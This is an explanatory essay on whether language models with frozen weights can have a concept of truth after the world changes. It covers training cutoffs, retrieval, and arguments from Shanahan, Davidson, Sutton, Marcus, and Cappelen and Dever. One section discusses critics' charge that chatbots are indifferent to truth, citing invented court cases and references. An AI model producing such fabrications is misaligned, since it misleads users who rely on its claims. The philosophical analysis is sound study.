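# Whether a language model with frozen weights can have a concept of truth once the world changes

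## What is frozen, what changes, and what the question asks

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one word or piece of a word at a time. Its weights are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Training sets these numbers before the model is released, and they normally stay the same afterward. Because the world keeps changing, the model can produce a sentence that was true when training ended but has since become false.

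Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what follows from this. Some conclude that such a system has no concept of truth. Others think it merely has outdated beliefs, and still others think the question applies only to the whole system of model, search tools and user. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from people meaning different things by "the model" and "truth", so this section begins with what stays fixed and what changes.

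### How the weights get their values

Training starts with weights set at random and a very large collection of text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model reads the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If θ stands for the weights and x₁, x₂, … for the tokens, the quantity that training tries to make small is

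L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Each term is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Suppose an article contains the words "the company's chief executive, Adams". If the model gave "Adams" a probability of 0.01, that token adds about 4.6 to the total, compared with about 0.7 at a probability of 0.5. An algorithm called gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would lower the total, makes those changes, and moves on to the next batch of text. After training on enough articles about Adams, the model gives the name a high probability in contexts like this one. The weights don't contain a single entry for "Adams heads the company" that could be looked up and corrected, as a database might. The formula also compares the model's prediction with what the writer wrote, whether or not it was true.

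After this stage, a model can continue text but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore put it through post-training, which uses smaller and more selective material. This usually includes sample conversations with good answers, ratings of which of two answers people prefer, and problems whose solutions a program can check. Post-training is a form of fine-tuning, which means further training that changes an already trained model's existing weights. It teaches the model some facts, but it mostly shapes how the model answers, such as when it declines, when it expresses doubt, and what it replies if a user asks how recent its information is.

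A model's weights usually stop changing once it is released. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, observe that the vast majority of providers label their models so that the weights under a given label do not change after release. This is trivially true of models whose weights anyone can download. Providers have practical reasons for keeping the weights fixed. The same weights serve every user, so a change prompted by one conversation would alter the answers in all the others. Further training on one subject can also worsen performance on another, so each change would require new tests, and businesses that build software on a model want it to behave the same way next month. Customers can pay for fine-tuning, but this produces a separate model and leaves the original unchanged. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*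 (2026) list fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash from November 2026. A few products are exceptions and continue to learn after release.

### The context, and the product around the model

A model with frozen weights can still change its answers, because they also depend on its context, which is the text it can read while answering, including instructions, the conversation so far and any documents supplied. The context is different in every conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a limit of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, enough for several long novels. When the conversation ends, the context is lost and the weights remain unchanged.

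A model's output depends on its weights, the context, and some randomness in picking each token. Because the weights are frozen, an event after training can affect what the model writes only if some trace of it gets into the context.

Companies know this and build products that fill the context. Most chat products place a block of instructions, the system prompt, before anything the user types. Paleka and colleagues report that the system prompt of Anthropic's chat product included a sentence that named Donald Trump as president and gave the date of his inauguration in January 2025. The model's stated cutoff was November 2024. A user who asked about the presidency would have received a correct and current answer because someone at the company had added that sentence.

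Retrieval works on the same principle at a larger scale. It fetches documents, for example by web search, and places them in the context. The retrieval system is separate from the model. Anthropic's *Models overview* describes web search as a tool that a model can accept and a customer's administrator can disable, and Google Cloud lists Google Search among several optional sources for its Gemini 4 models. Google also sells a "Memory Bank", which keeps notes from past conversations outside the model so that software can fetch them in later ones. Such a product stores text and puts it back in the context, so somebody who uses it for a few weeks may well conclude that the model has learned something about them, even though its weights have not changed.

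So "Does Claude know who heads the company?" can be a question about the bare model, with its weights and a nearly empty context, or about a product that can look things up. The answers can differ even on the same day and with the same weights.

### Where the training text ends

A model's training cutoff is the date after which little or no text was included in its training data. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* warns that a model may lack information about later events and may answer questions about them inaccurately.

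Developers state the cutoff in their technical documentation, though not all in the same way. Anthropic publishes a "reliable knowledge cutoff" alongside a "training data cutoff". The two can differ because people keep writing about a month for years afterward, so the last few months before the data ends are thinly covered. For the company's recent models, the dates are the same. Both are January 2026 in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and June 2026 in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*. Anthropic also gives June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2, so a newer model does not always have a later cutoff.

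In the table below, the second date for the two Gemini models comes from Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. For GPT-6 Astra, it is the launch date on Amazon's cloud service, from AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*. For Claude Fable 5.2, it is the date Google Cloud began offering it. The gap starts at the end of the cutoff month.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Available | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 9 November 2026 | about 4 |
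| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 8 September 2026 | about 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 (January 2025 in some domains) | 2 September 2026 | about 5 (or 19) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | about 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | about 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | 18 November 2025 | between 9 and 10 |

Developers need some of that time for post-training and testing. The gap keeps growing after release, because a model stays in service for a year or more. Anthropic has promised not to retire Claude Fable 5 before 9 June 2027, and by then its training text will be at least sixteen months old.

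A model's knowledge cutoff can differ by domain. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, the model should have information up to March 2026 in some domains, but its knowledge may stop at January 2025 in others. Google's *Gemini models* also gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests that Google added newer training text to an older base, though it does not say so.

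Stated cutoffs can also be imprecise, and Paleka and colleagues call them "more of a guideline than a guarantee". The date a developer gives may refer only to the first stage of training, while the user ratings used in post-training are collected later and can contain newer information. They asked a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when President Biden had met President Xi in 2023, and it replied that there was no public record of a specific meeting. When they added a line to the system prompt saying that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They point out that this may not be a leak, since the press was already discussing a visit in October and the model could have guessed. Either way, a model's statement about where its information ends is itself a product of training and can be wrong, so the only firm limit is the release date.

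### Adams and Baker

Suppose a model's training text ends in June 2025. Adams headed a company until March 2026, and Baker has headed it since. In December 2026 someone asks the bare model, "Who heads the company?", and it answers, "Adams".

That answer was correct in June 2025. It was still correct in January 2026 because Adams happened to stay, although the weights contained nothing from the previous half-year. From March 2026 the answer was stale, meaning that it had once been correct but no longer was. The model did not change during this time. If the same user tells it that Baker is in charge, its reply may even contradict the user, and chatbots have produced similar denials of real events.

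If the model writes "Adams heads the company", it makes an undated claim, which is a claim about the present. Later events can make such a claim false, and in this case they did. "In 2024 Adams headed the company" is a dated claim, which states its time and so cannot be made false by later events. Only undated claims go stale, so much of what a model can write is unaffected, including most of history and all of arithmetic, which does not involve time.

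A frozen model can write dated claims that stay true, such as "As of June 2025, Adams headed the company." But a user can infer from this who heads the company now only by assuming that nothing has changed since. The claim "In April 2026 Baker headed the company" is also true and will stay true, but the weights contain no information about it.

Dating the claims in training text is harder than it sounds. Journalists write "Adams, who heads the company" and put the date only at the top of the page, if anywhere. An article from 2015 may describe Adams's predecessor in the same present tense. The model is trained on articles from many different dates, so it gives even the outdated answer "Adams" only because something in training favoured the latest of several names.

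### Three questions and two accounts of truth

The question of whether a frozen model "has truth" runs together three questions, which can have different answers:

1. Does the model have the concept of truth at all?
2. Does it represent what was true at its cutoff?
3. Do its representations stay matched to the world as the world changes?

The third question is the easiest to answer for the bare model. Philosophers say a belief tracks a fact if the belief would have been different had the fact been different. Suppose the company had replaced Adams in August 2025 instead of the following March. The weights and the empty context would have been the same, so the model's answer would still have been "Adams". A bare model therefore tracks nothing that happens after its cutoff. All sides can accept this, but they disagree about what it implies for the other two questions and about whether the bare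 model is the right thing to ask about.

The second question is whether the model internally represents a sentence as true, and not just as something people often write. In June 2025, "Adams heads the company" was true and "Baker heads the company" was false. The weights certainly make the first sentence more likely than the second, but we need experiments to find out whether they also represent it as true.

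The first question depends on what truth is, and philosophers have long disagreed about that. On the correspondence account, truth is a relation between a claim and the world, and a claim is true when it matches how things are. If "Adams heads the company" is true, it is true because Adams holds that position.

On the deflationary account, there is no such deep relation to explain. To say it is true that Adams heads the company is just to say that Adams heads the company. The word "true" is useful mainly because it lets people endorse claims they cannot repeat one by one, as in "everything the auditor wrote is true".

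A deflationist sets the easier test, which is roughly whether the model uses the word "true" according to a rule. Under this rule, "Adams heads the company", said at time t, is true if and only if Adams heads the company at t. A model can follow the rule in December 2026 and still be wrong about who heads the company, because the rule gives the condition for the sentence to be true without settling whether that condition is met. Its mistake about Adams would then be a fault in its information rather than in its grasp of truth.

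The correspondence account seems to require more. A thinker with the concept of truth must in some sense grasp that the truth of a claim depends on something other than claims, and it is fair to wonder whether a system trained on text could ever grasp what that something is. Still, frozen weights alone do not rule out having the concept, since people with false beliefs have it too. They rule it out only if having the concept requires being able to notice when the world no longer matches one's beliefs and to revise them.

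## The case that a frozen model has no notion of truth

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, thinks that having beliefs does require the ability to revise them. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he argued that a language model taken by itself "has no notion of truth or falsehood, properly speaking". He was writing about what he called the bare-bones model, without the chat product around it. He makes the argument in pieces, and put in order it runs roughly like this:

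1. A system has a notion of truth only if it has the means to use that notion in something like the way people do.
2. People use it by checking what they say against something outside themselves, such as the world or the agreement of other speakers, and by changing their beliefs when the evidence goes against them.
3. A bare model only predicts which words are likely to follow other words. It has no access to any external reality against which to measure its words, and no way to apply another outside standard.
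4. So a bare model has no notion of truth or falsehood.
5. Nothing counts as a belief about the shared world unless its holder can update beliefs appropriately in the light of evidence from that world, which is an essential part of telling truth from falsehood.
6. So a bare model has no beliefs in the full sense either.

None of these steps depends on the training cutoff. If they are sound, they apply as much on the day training ends, while "Adams heads the company" is still true, as they do after Baker has taken over. Shanahan's objection is that the model lacks access to the world, and a stale answer only makes that lack visible to a user. He considered a system that regularly consults Wikipedia and edits the model's weights to keep its predictions accurate, and wrote that the model inside it would still be a sequence predictor with no more access to the world than before. Frozen weights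 therefore matter to his argument only because they close off one route by which a system might update.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from its examples. A model will continue "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed with "the Shire", and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". A reader sees a fact about the world, a fact about a novel and a line from a nursery rhyme, but the model has predicted likely next words in all three cases. Shanahan concludes that knowing which word is likely to come next is different from knowing a fact. The nursery rhyme shows the difference, because someone can know that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle twinkle" even though "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state a fact that anyone could know.

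He is right about that, but the point is less conclusive than it seems, because the examples describe the task a model performs and not how the model performs it. A student completing sentences in a geography exam is also producing continuations, and the easiest way to complete many of them is to know some geography.

### A claim that experiments can test

Shanahan anticipated this reply. He granted that training might produce internal mechanisms that nobody designed, and that a model "encodes" knowledge the way an encyclopedia does. But he held that no such mechanism can in itself be sensitive to whether the predicted words are true.

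Unlike most of the argument, this looks like a claim about what goes on inside the model, and experiments can test it. Researchers can give a model true and false sentences that are about equally likely as text, record its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output), and check whether these differ systematically between the true and false sentences. Several groups have run such experiments.

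Whether a positive result would refute Shanahan's claim depends on what "sensitive" means. It could mean that the model's internal state differs between "Adams heads the company" and "Baker heads the company" at a time when Adams heads it. On this reading, the claim is false if experiments find such a difference and it isn't just a difference in how common the sentences are. "Sensitive" could also mean tracking the facts, which a bare model cannot do for anything after its cutoff, whatever experiments find in its activations.

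Shanahan's qualification "in themselves" may mean that no internal mechanism could count as sensitive to truth unless the system around it can check the world. If so, experiments are irrelevant, but the claim only restates that the model lacks access to the world, and gives no further reason to think that this lack rules out a notion of truth.

### Shanahan's clarification

When Shanahan writes that language models don't literally have beliefs, he means that the word "belief" doesn't always suit what a model writes, even where it would suit a person who said the same thing. He dislikes metaphysical claims about what something is or is not. Some readers took him to mean that a chatbot is just a next-word predictor and therefore cannot have beliefs. He rejected that view in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) and regretted some of his wording.

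He ranks systems by how few caveats the word "belief" needs when applied to them. The bare model ranks lowest because it does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, and he finds it misleading to speak of the beliefs of something completely passive. A simple chatbot ranks next because it at least behaves in some way. Above it are models that also take in images, then models that can fetch web pages or run code, and finally models that control a robot or a figure in a virtual world.

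He illustrates the top of the range with a pot of water. One person asks another whether the pot is full, and the other walks over, looks in and reports back. He thinks the word "belief" was originally used in scenes like this, where people find something out and then adjust what they say and do. A simple chatbot can't take part in such a scene, but one with web search can do something a little like it when a user asks who heads the company. It relies on a page somebody else wrote, though, and doesn't observe the company directly.

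The clarification makes Shanahan's position easier to accept, but it also limits what follows from it. If "the model has no notion of truth" is advice about how to use words, it leaves open whether the model represents "Adams heads the company" as true or only as something people often write. And once the appropriateness of a word like "belief" comes in degrees, people can reasonably set different standards for using it. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, set a lower standard than Shanahan does. They point out that people ascribe beliefs to animals without supposing that those beliefs work exactly as ours do, and they think a similarly undemanding sense of "belief" can apply to language models. They are more cautious about ascribing consciousness, which they consider far more demanding.

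Shanahan's *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) brings the same attention to the use of words to consciousness, setting aside tool use and memory across conversations. It observes that a computer can pause a model between one token and the next for any length of time without affecting what the model eventually writes. A cook's brain couldn't pause like that without consequences, because the pan would boil over in the meantime. So a model paused halfway through a sentence about Adams and resumed two years later would finish the sentence as though nothing had happened. But Shanahan doesn't regard the gap between chatbots and people as permanent. In *Large Language Models*, an overview of his work, he writes that the failure of basic chatbots to find things out by interacting with the world "isn't an inherent limitation".

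### Davidson on being surprised

Forty years before Shanahan, the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that belief is connected to the discovery of error. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he argued against the idea that animals without language can think. He claimed that nobody can have a belief without the concept of belief, and he used surprise to explain why.

Suppose I believe there is a coin in my pocket, then empty the pocket and find no coin. If one belief simply replaces another, I have changed my mind, but I am not surprised in Davidson's sense. To be surprised, I have to be aware of the contrast between what I believed and what I believe now. I have to think that my earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. This also involves the idea of truth, because I can regard my belief as mistaken only if I have the idea of a reality that doesn't depend on what I believe. Davidson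 requires only that a believer be open to surprises of this kind, not that every belief come with such reflections.

This condition is stricter than the ability to update. Davidson says that a creature may learn, generalise and change its behaviour in useful ways without grasping the contrast between what it believes and what is the case. By this standard, changing a model's weights every night would not be enough to give it a concept of truth.

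He then argues that only creatures with language have the contrast. Two speakers who talk about the same object can each compare the other's view of it with their own. He likens this to surveyors' triangulation, which uses two positions to work out how far away something is. He admits that he doesn't know how to prove that this is the only way to acquire the idea of objective truth.

Davidson asks whether there can be belief without language. Shanahan, who cites him, asks what else a system that already produces plenty of language needs before one of its sentences reflects a belief. Davidson also holds that linguistic communication is enough to show that someone grasps the contrast between belief and reality, so his argument would count in a chatbot's favour if a conversation with it were communication in his full sense. But Davidson thinks that understanding another speaker requires sharing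 that speaker's world, and Shanahan denies that simple chatbots share ours.

Roskies, in *Davidson's Master Argument*, challenges Davidson's argument by asking what "the concept of belief" involves. If it involves understanding that other people can hold false beliefs, many psychologists would say that children lack it until about age four, yet two-year-olds plainly have beliefs and tell us about them. If it involves only some grasp that the world can differ from how one takes it to be, language seems unnecessary. In one experiment, researchers put two toys behind a screen, one after the other, and then lowered the screen. Five-month-old infants looked longer when only one toy was there than when both were. Monkeys also respond to violated expectations.

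Roskies's objection breaks the connection between belief and language but not the one between belief and surprise, which matters more for language models. A model can write "I was wrong, Baker is in charge" after a user shows it the news. It is hard to tell from that sentence whether the model has noticed an error or has only produced the sort of sentence that tends to follow a correction.

### Sutton's objection that there is no ground truth

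Richard Sutton denies that language models can be surprised. He set out this view in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards for the results of its actions.

Sutton argues that knowledge requires ground truth, meaning something that determines whether a prediction or action was right. A system that predicts an event can compare its prediction with what happens. For a system that acts for a reward, the right action is the one that brings the reward. Sutton says a language model in use has no ground truth, because nothing in the setup determines whether its reply was the right thing to write. It has learned what a person would say in a given situation, which is different from learning what will happen. He also rejects the common suggestion that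 such training gives a model useful prior knowledge on which later learning can build. He argues that prior knowledge is an initial belief about the truth, and that without ground truth there is no truth for that belief to be about.

Patel objected that a model will predict what the user is likely to say next if asked. Sutton agreed that it would answer, but said it would not adjust if the user then said something else. Patel also pointed to models that abandon one approach to a mathematics problem and try another, and asked whether next-token prediction wasn't itself predicting and then updating on the surprise. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, not how the world responds.

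Patel has a point about training. Information theorists call the penalty that each token adds in training its "surprisal". In the first stage of training, a model also predicts whatever text comes next, not only what it should say. That includes the other person's reply in a dialogue and the final score in a match report. These are records of things that happened, although training checks the model's predictions only against the text. Sutton's description fits a chatbot in use much better, because by then prediction errors no longer change the weights.

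Sutton emphasized this more in a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026). He said that people do a lot of post-training to make sure a language model's knowledge is right, and then they freeze it. This keeps undated claims correct only until the facts change. Khurram Javed, his former student, added that more context changes the model's state but that the model has stopped learning. The two have founded Oak Lab to build systems that never stop learning, so they have a commercial interest in the matter. They acknowledge exceptions, such as the autocomplete model in the programming tool Cursor, whose developers update its weights with data from many users at once.

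Sutton and Davidson both care about surprise, but they would disagree about the minds of animals such as squirrels. Sutton considers a squirrel close to a model of intelligence because it learns from what happens to it, and he regards language as a thin layer on top. Davidson holds that a squirrel has no beliefs, because it cannot think of a belief as mistaken. So their arguments don't simply add up to a stronger case against language models. Continual learning would satisfy Sutton and real conversation would satisfy Davidson, but neither change would do much to answer the other man's objection.

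### Marcus on being stuck in the past

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, wrote *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* in January 2026, after ChatGPT and Perplexity had denied that the United States had captured Nicolás Maduro. He argued that "pure" language models are inevitably stuck at the time of their training because they correlate words and lack "stable, revisable world models". In his view, everything else, including web search, is an add-on that works more or less reliably.

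A bare model with an empty context can fairly be called stuck in the past, but it doesn't follow that the model has no notion of truth. A system with an excellent model of the world as of June 2025 would also answer "Adams" in December 2026 if nobody had told it about Baker. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss a similar mistaken inference, in which many people took models' frequent miscounting of the letter "r" in "strawberry" as a sign of poor reasoning. A model receives the word as a few tokens and has no direct access to the letters, so the error is more like a problem of eyesight. A failure counts against an ability only if no other explanation fits equally well, and missing information usually explains a stale answer just as well.

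Marcus's terms "stable" and "revisable" are more useful than his diagnosis. In a frozen model, only the weights are stable and only the context can be revised. A person's view of who runs a company is normally both stable and revisable, since it stays the same until there is a reason to change it, and then the change lasts. Software that stores notes and feeds them back into the context can imitate this, and Marcus would presumably count it as an addition to the model.

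### Indifference to truth is a different charge

Critics also accuse language models of not caring about truth. *When the Wrong AI Gets Called "Bullshit"* recounts how Hicks and colleagues applied the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's notion of bullshit to ChatGPT. Frankfurt used the word for speech produced without concern for whether it is true, unlike lying, where the speaker pays attention to the truth in order to hide it.

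The charge that ChatGPT produces bullshit is meant to hold whether or not it has a mind. If it has no intentions, it doesn't intend to tell the truth, and if it does have them, they come from its design, and it was designed to produce text that sounds human rather than text that is accurate. A rock is also indifferent to truth, but ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like claims about the world. *When the Wrong AI Gets Called "Bullshit"* objects that Frankfurt's notion of bullshit presupposes somebody capable of knowing and caring, so applying it to a language model is a category error.

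Whichever side is right, indifference to truth and inability to update can each occur without the other. A student who bluffs through an essay could look up the facts but doesn't bother. A sailor alone at sea without a radio may care a great deal who won the election but have no way to find out. Similarly to the student's case, someone could retrain a model every hour and still reward it only for sounding good.

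Indifference to truth and inability to update should also produce different errors. An indifferent model should make mistakes on any subject, including the past, whenever a false sentence sounds as good as a true one, while a model that can't update makes mistakes about what has changed since its cutoff. We would expect even a careful source with old information to answer "Adams" in December 2026, so that answer is poor evidence of indifference. Invented court cases and references are much better evidence. The claim about design has also become harder to maintain, because post-training rewards a model for correct answers to problems that a program can check.

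### Does updating during training count?

Shanahan and Sutton both require a system to respond to evidence, and a language model did respond to text while its developers were training it. If the company had replaced Adams in 2023, journalists would have written different articles, gradient descent would have produced different weights, and the model would now give a different answer. Up to the cutoff, then, the weights depended on the facts through what people wrote. It remains open whether this past dependence is enough or whether the model must still be able to update.

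A history of updates cannot be enough by itself. Volunteers constantly correct Wikipedia in response to evidence, yet Shanahan is surely right that saying Wikipedia "knew" where Burundi is would be a figure of speech. But requiring a believer to be able to take in evidence right now also seems too strict. A woman in deep sleep can't follow the news, but she still has the concept of truth, and she still believes that Adams heads the company if she believed it when she went to bed. We say this because she would change her mind if she woke up and read about Baker, so how she would respond to evidence seems to be what matters.

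Frozen weights fix how a model responds to every possible context, including an empty one, so its answer can still change when the context does. Suppose a model would answer "Baker" after reading a reliable report of the change, but would still answer "Adams" after reading an obvious joke about it. That pattern of responses is in the weights before anyone shows the model either text. Javed comes close to conceding this in the Sequoia Capital interview, where he says that a model has already learned to use new information in its state when it makes the next prediction. He doesn't call this use of new information learning, and perhaps it isn't. But Shanahan's condition was the ability to update beliefs in the light of evidence, and he never said that the update has to be stored in the weights.

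His word "appropriately" is harder to satisfy. The first stage of training fits the model to text whether or not the text is true, so a rumour about Adams in a thousand articles influences the model more than the one article that corrects it. Someone who believed whatever they had read most often would constantly update their beliefs, but we would hesitate to say they could tell truth from falsehood. But the training text is also full of corrections, retractions and arguments about who was right, and a model that kept track of which sources are reliable would predict these better. We can't tell from the training objective alone whether a given model does this. We need experiments on what the model represents internally and on what it does with conflicting documents.

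Shanahan could still object that a context only contains more words, so a model only ever compares words with other words. A historian who works entirely from archives is in a similar position when she studies the Middle Ages, but she learned what documents are, and how they can mislead, by living among people and things. Shanahan thinks talk of belief belongs to that kind of life. Cappelen and Dever, two philosophers who defend AI cognition across the board, evidently think a system can have beliefs without living that way.

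## The case that out-of-date beliefs are still beliefs about what is true

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, which believes, knows and wants things. They start from the observation that ChatGPT answers questions, rather than from a theory of belief. In their view, answering a question requires understanding it, understanding it requires knowing what the words mean, and knowing anything requires having beliefs.

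Critics usually respond that the model lacks something assertion requires, such as a body or a concept of truth. Cappelen and Dever's favourite reply is to accept the requirement and conclude that the model meets it. Suppose detectives have Smith's signed confession to shooting Jones, and someone objects that the murderer must own a gun and that most people in the area don't. The detectives should conclude that Smith owns a gun. Likewise, if making assertions requires a concept of truth, and ChatGPT plainly makes assertions, then ChatGPT has that concept.

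The reply is only as strong as the evidence that ChatGPT asserts things, and much of that evidence is how the exchange seems to users. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) accepts that people's judgments about chatbots reflect anthropomorphizing assumptions, which makes those judgments weaker evidence. Cappelen and Dever admit that many opponents will find this reply unsatisfying, so they also give arguments that don't depend on it.

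### How little the concept of truth may require

They complain that people who deny ChatGPT a concept of truth hardly ever explain what having one involves. On the deflationary account, which they describe as a dominant view among specialists, to have the concept a speaker only has to recognise equivalences such as "snow is white" being true if and only if snow is white. When they asked ChatGPT whether it was true or false that Bergen is in Norway, it said it was true.

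One correct answer is weak evidence that a model has a concept of truth, because a system that had seen a lot of quizzes could produce it. A harder test would be to ask the model whether "Adams heads the company" was true when a newspaper printed it in 2024, whether the same sentence is true today, and how the two answers could differ. A model could pass this test even if its weights were years out of date.

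Defenders of the correspondence account will want more than this. Cappelen and Dever reply that these critics must specify which richer notion is missing, and add that ChatGPT explains the rival theories of truth better than most undergraduates who have studied philosophy. The second point doesn't help them much, because a model could recite the correspondence theory perfectly without grasping that anything exists beyond the text.

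### Where an aim at truth could come from

A speaker can have the concept of truth without caring about it, so Cappelen and Dever also try to explain how a program trained to continue text could come to aim at truth. Because the people who wrote the training text mostly intended to write true things, the text is largely true, and a model trained on it writes largely true sentences. They compare this to children, who grow up among people who mostly tell the truth and pick up the habit.

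A model can habitually write true sentences without aiming at truth. Philosophers have two standard accounts of how something without intentions of its own gets a purpose. A heart's purpose is to circulate blood because evolution favoured hearts that did so, and a juicer's purpose is to extract juice because its designers intended that. Neither account fits a language model well, since it has no ancestors and its developers cannot foresee what its weights will look like. Cappelen and Dever propose that a model's purpose can come from its development, in which weight settings that score well in training carry over into the next round and settings that score badly fade. They think it would be unacceptably human-centred to accept that feedback from evolution can create aims while denying that feedback from training can.

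The comparison with the heart creates a problem for Cappelen and Dever, though. Evolution favoured hearts because they circulated blood, and the first stage of training favours weights because they predict text. By the same reasoning, the model's aim should be to predict text, much of which is novels, advertisements and jokes. Cappelen and Dever cite a similar objection from the philosopher Emma Borg, who thinks the standard for these models' output is plausibility, not truth. They answer that people are also biased and talk a lot of nonsense, yet most theorists still think people aim at truth. This shows that a model could make errors and still aim at truth, but not that it does. They would have a better argument if they appealed to post-training that rewards correct answers.

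Their account also leaves open which truth the model would be aiming at. A journalist who wrote "Adams heads the company" in 2024 was trying to write something true at the time, and she succeeded. A model that writes the same sentence in December 2026, when Adams no longer heads the company, repeats her words without achieving her aim. The model might have learned to aim at what was true when its sources wrote, or at what is true when it is used. The first stage of training would do little to separate these aims, because every writer was writing in what was then the present.

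### Two answers to Shanahan

Shanahan holds that a believer must be able to update appropriately on evidence. Cappelen and Dever's first answer is that many people update badly. Dogmatic and biased people often ignore evidence, and we call their beliefs irrational but still think they have beliefs.

However, Shanahan requires the ability to revise beliefs, which a person can have without using it. Someone who refuses to read any news about Baker could still change his mind if he read some. Grace Helton (2020) applies the requirement to people in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*. She argues that anyone who believes something is able to revise it in response to relevant counter-evidence, using the psychological mechanisms and skills they have at the time. If they can't, they are in some other state, such as supposing or pretending. She accepts that this means revising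 our ordinary view of what counts as a belief. So pointing to stubborn people doesn't refute Shanahan, because a defender can reply either that they could revise their beliefs or that what they have were never beliefs.

Cappelen and Dever's second answer is that ChatGPT does update. They told it about a bag of 1,000 marbles, of which 999 were red and large and one was blue and small. Someone had picked a marble at random. Asked how confident it was that the marble was red, ChatGPT put the figure at 99.9%. They then told it that the marble was small, and it lowered the figure to 0%. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

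P(red | small) = P(small | red) × P(red) / P(small) = 0 × 0.999 / 0.001 = 0

ChatGPT then said only that the marble was "very likely" blue, although the information given implied that it was blue. Cappelen and Dever attribute this to excessive caution and think it is not obvious that people would have done better.

The example shows that a model's output can respond sensibly to new information. But ChatGPT had no opinion about this bag before the conversation, because the user supplied every fact about it. Its first answer was also correct given what it had been told. The right figure was 99.9% given the first message and 0% given both, and a student could have calculated both figures before anyone drew a marble. The contents of the bag did not change between the two answers. The exchange shows inference from facts in the context, whereas a model that has to give up "Adams" must correct a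 claim stored in its weights. Many articles supported that claim, and it was true until the world changed.

In a closer test, the experimenter would ask the model who heads the company, show it a dated report that Baker took over in March 2026, and then ask who heads the company now and who headed it in 2025. A model that had merely swapped one name for the other might answer "Baker" to both questions, while one that had understood the report would name Baker for the present and keep its original answer for 2025.

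Other research suggests that the marble exchange was not a fluke. Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested models from five families before any post-training. They found that the larger and more capable models changed their probabilities more consistently with the theorem when evidence appeared in the context. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single hidden quantity, inferred from a model's answers and interpreted as its degree of belief, could predict how the model would respond to new prompts. They concluded that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs. This is a modest claim about prediction, but it should count as evidence of belief if we use the word "belief" to explain what something does.

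*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) points out that a model's answer, even when correctly updated, doesn't show how much evidence it would take to change that answer. In its experiments, models were given a rate and then questioned in two ways that should have made no difference to an ideal reasoner. With one question, no amount of further evidence changed the models' answers, while with the other, the stated rate counted for as much as 54 observations. The largest models came no closer to the correct weighting than the smallest. So two models that both answer "Baker" after reading the report could respond very differently to the next document.

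### Being told things

Shanahan might object that the marble example only gives the model more words. Cappelen and Dever answer that being told something is a way of encountering a fact. Most of us know about Plato only through what other people wrote, and we can still think about him. Cappelen and Dever hold that training similarly connects a model to people and events through the writers who described them. If they are right, the model's "Adams" refers to Adams and its answer is about the company, as it must be to be false.

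Cappelen and Dever also consider the objection that a model cannot check what it is told. A person who doubts her eyes can touch the object, while a model has only testimony. They reply that further testimony can settle doubts about earlier testimony, and that nobody, human or otherwise, can check all their evidence directly against the world. This seems right, but it assumes that further testimony keeps arriving. The weights receive none after the training cutoff, and a bare model cannot seek out more.

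### Does "Adams heads the company" change its truth value?

If the model has a belief about Adams, it isn't obvious what that belief is. In philosophy, a proposition is what a person believes or what a sentence expresses. According to eternalism, a proposition that is true at one time is true at all times, because it includes any date it needs. According to temporalism, some propositions leave the time out, so they can be true in June and false in December.

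Temporalism, the older view, holds that a complete statement can be true at some times and false at others. Faria's *Time, Thought, and Vulnerability* (2021) traces it to Aristotle and the Stoics, who treated "Dion is walking" as such a statement. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, rejected this view. Berit Brogaard's *Transient Truths* (2012) quotes his example of a sentence that gives the population of the German Empire as 52 million. Frege said that the sentence doesn't express a complete thought until somebody adds a time, such as noon on 1 January 1897, and that it is then permanently true or false. In ordinary speech, the moment of speaking usually supplies the date.

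The logician Arthur Prior thought this misdescribed what people have in mind. He admitted that half the time he had forgotten the date and had to ask someone before writing a cheque, yet he still made himself understood. People who say "Thank goodness that's over!" are not expressing relief that something ended on 15 June 1954, even if that is the date.

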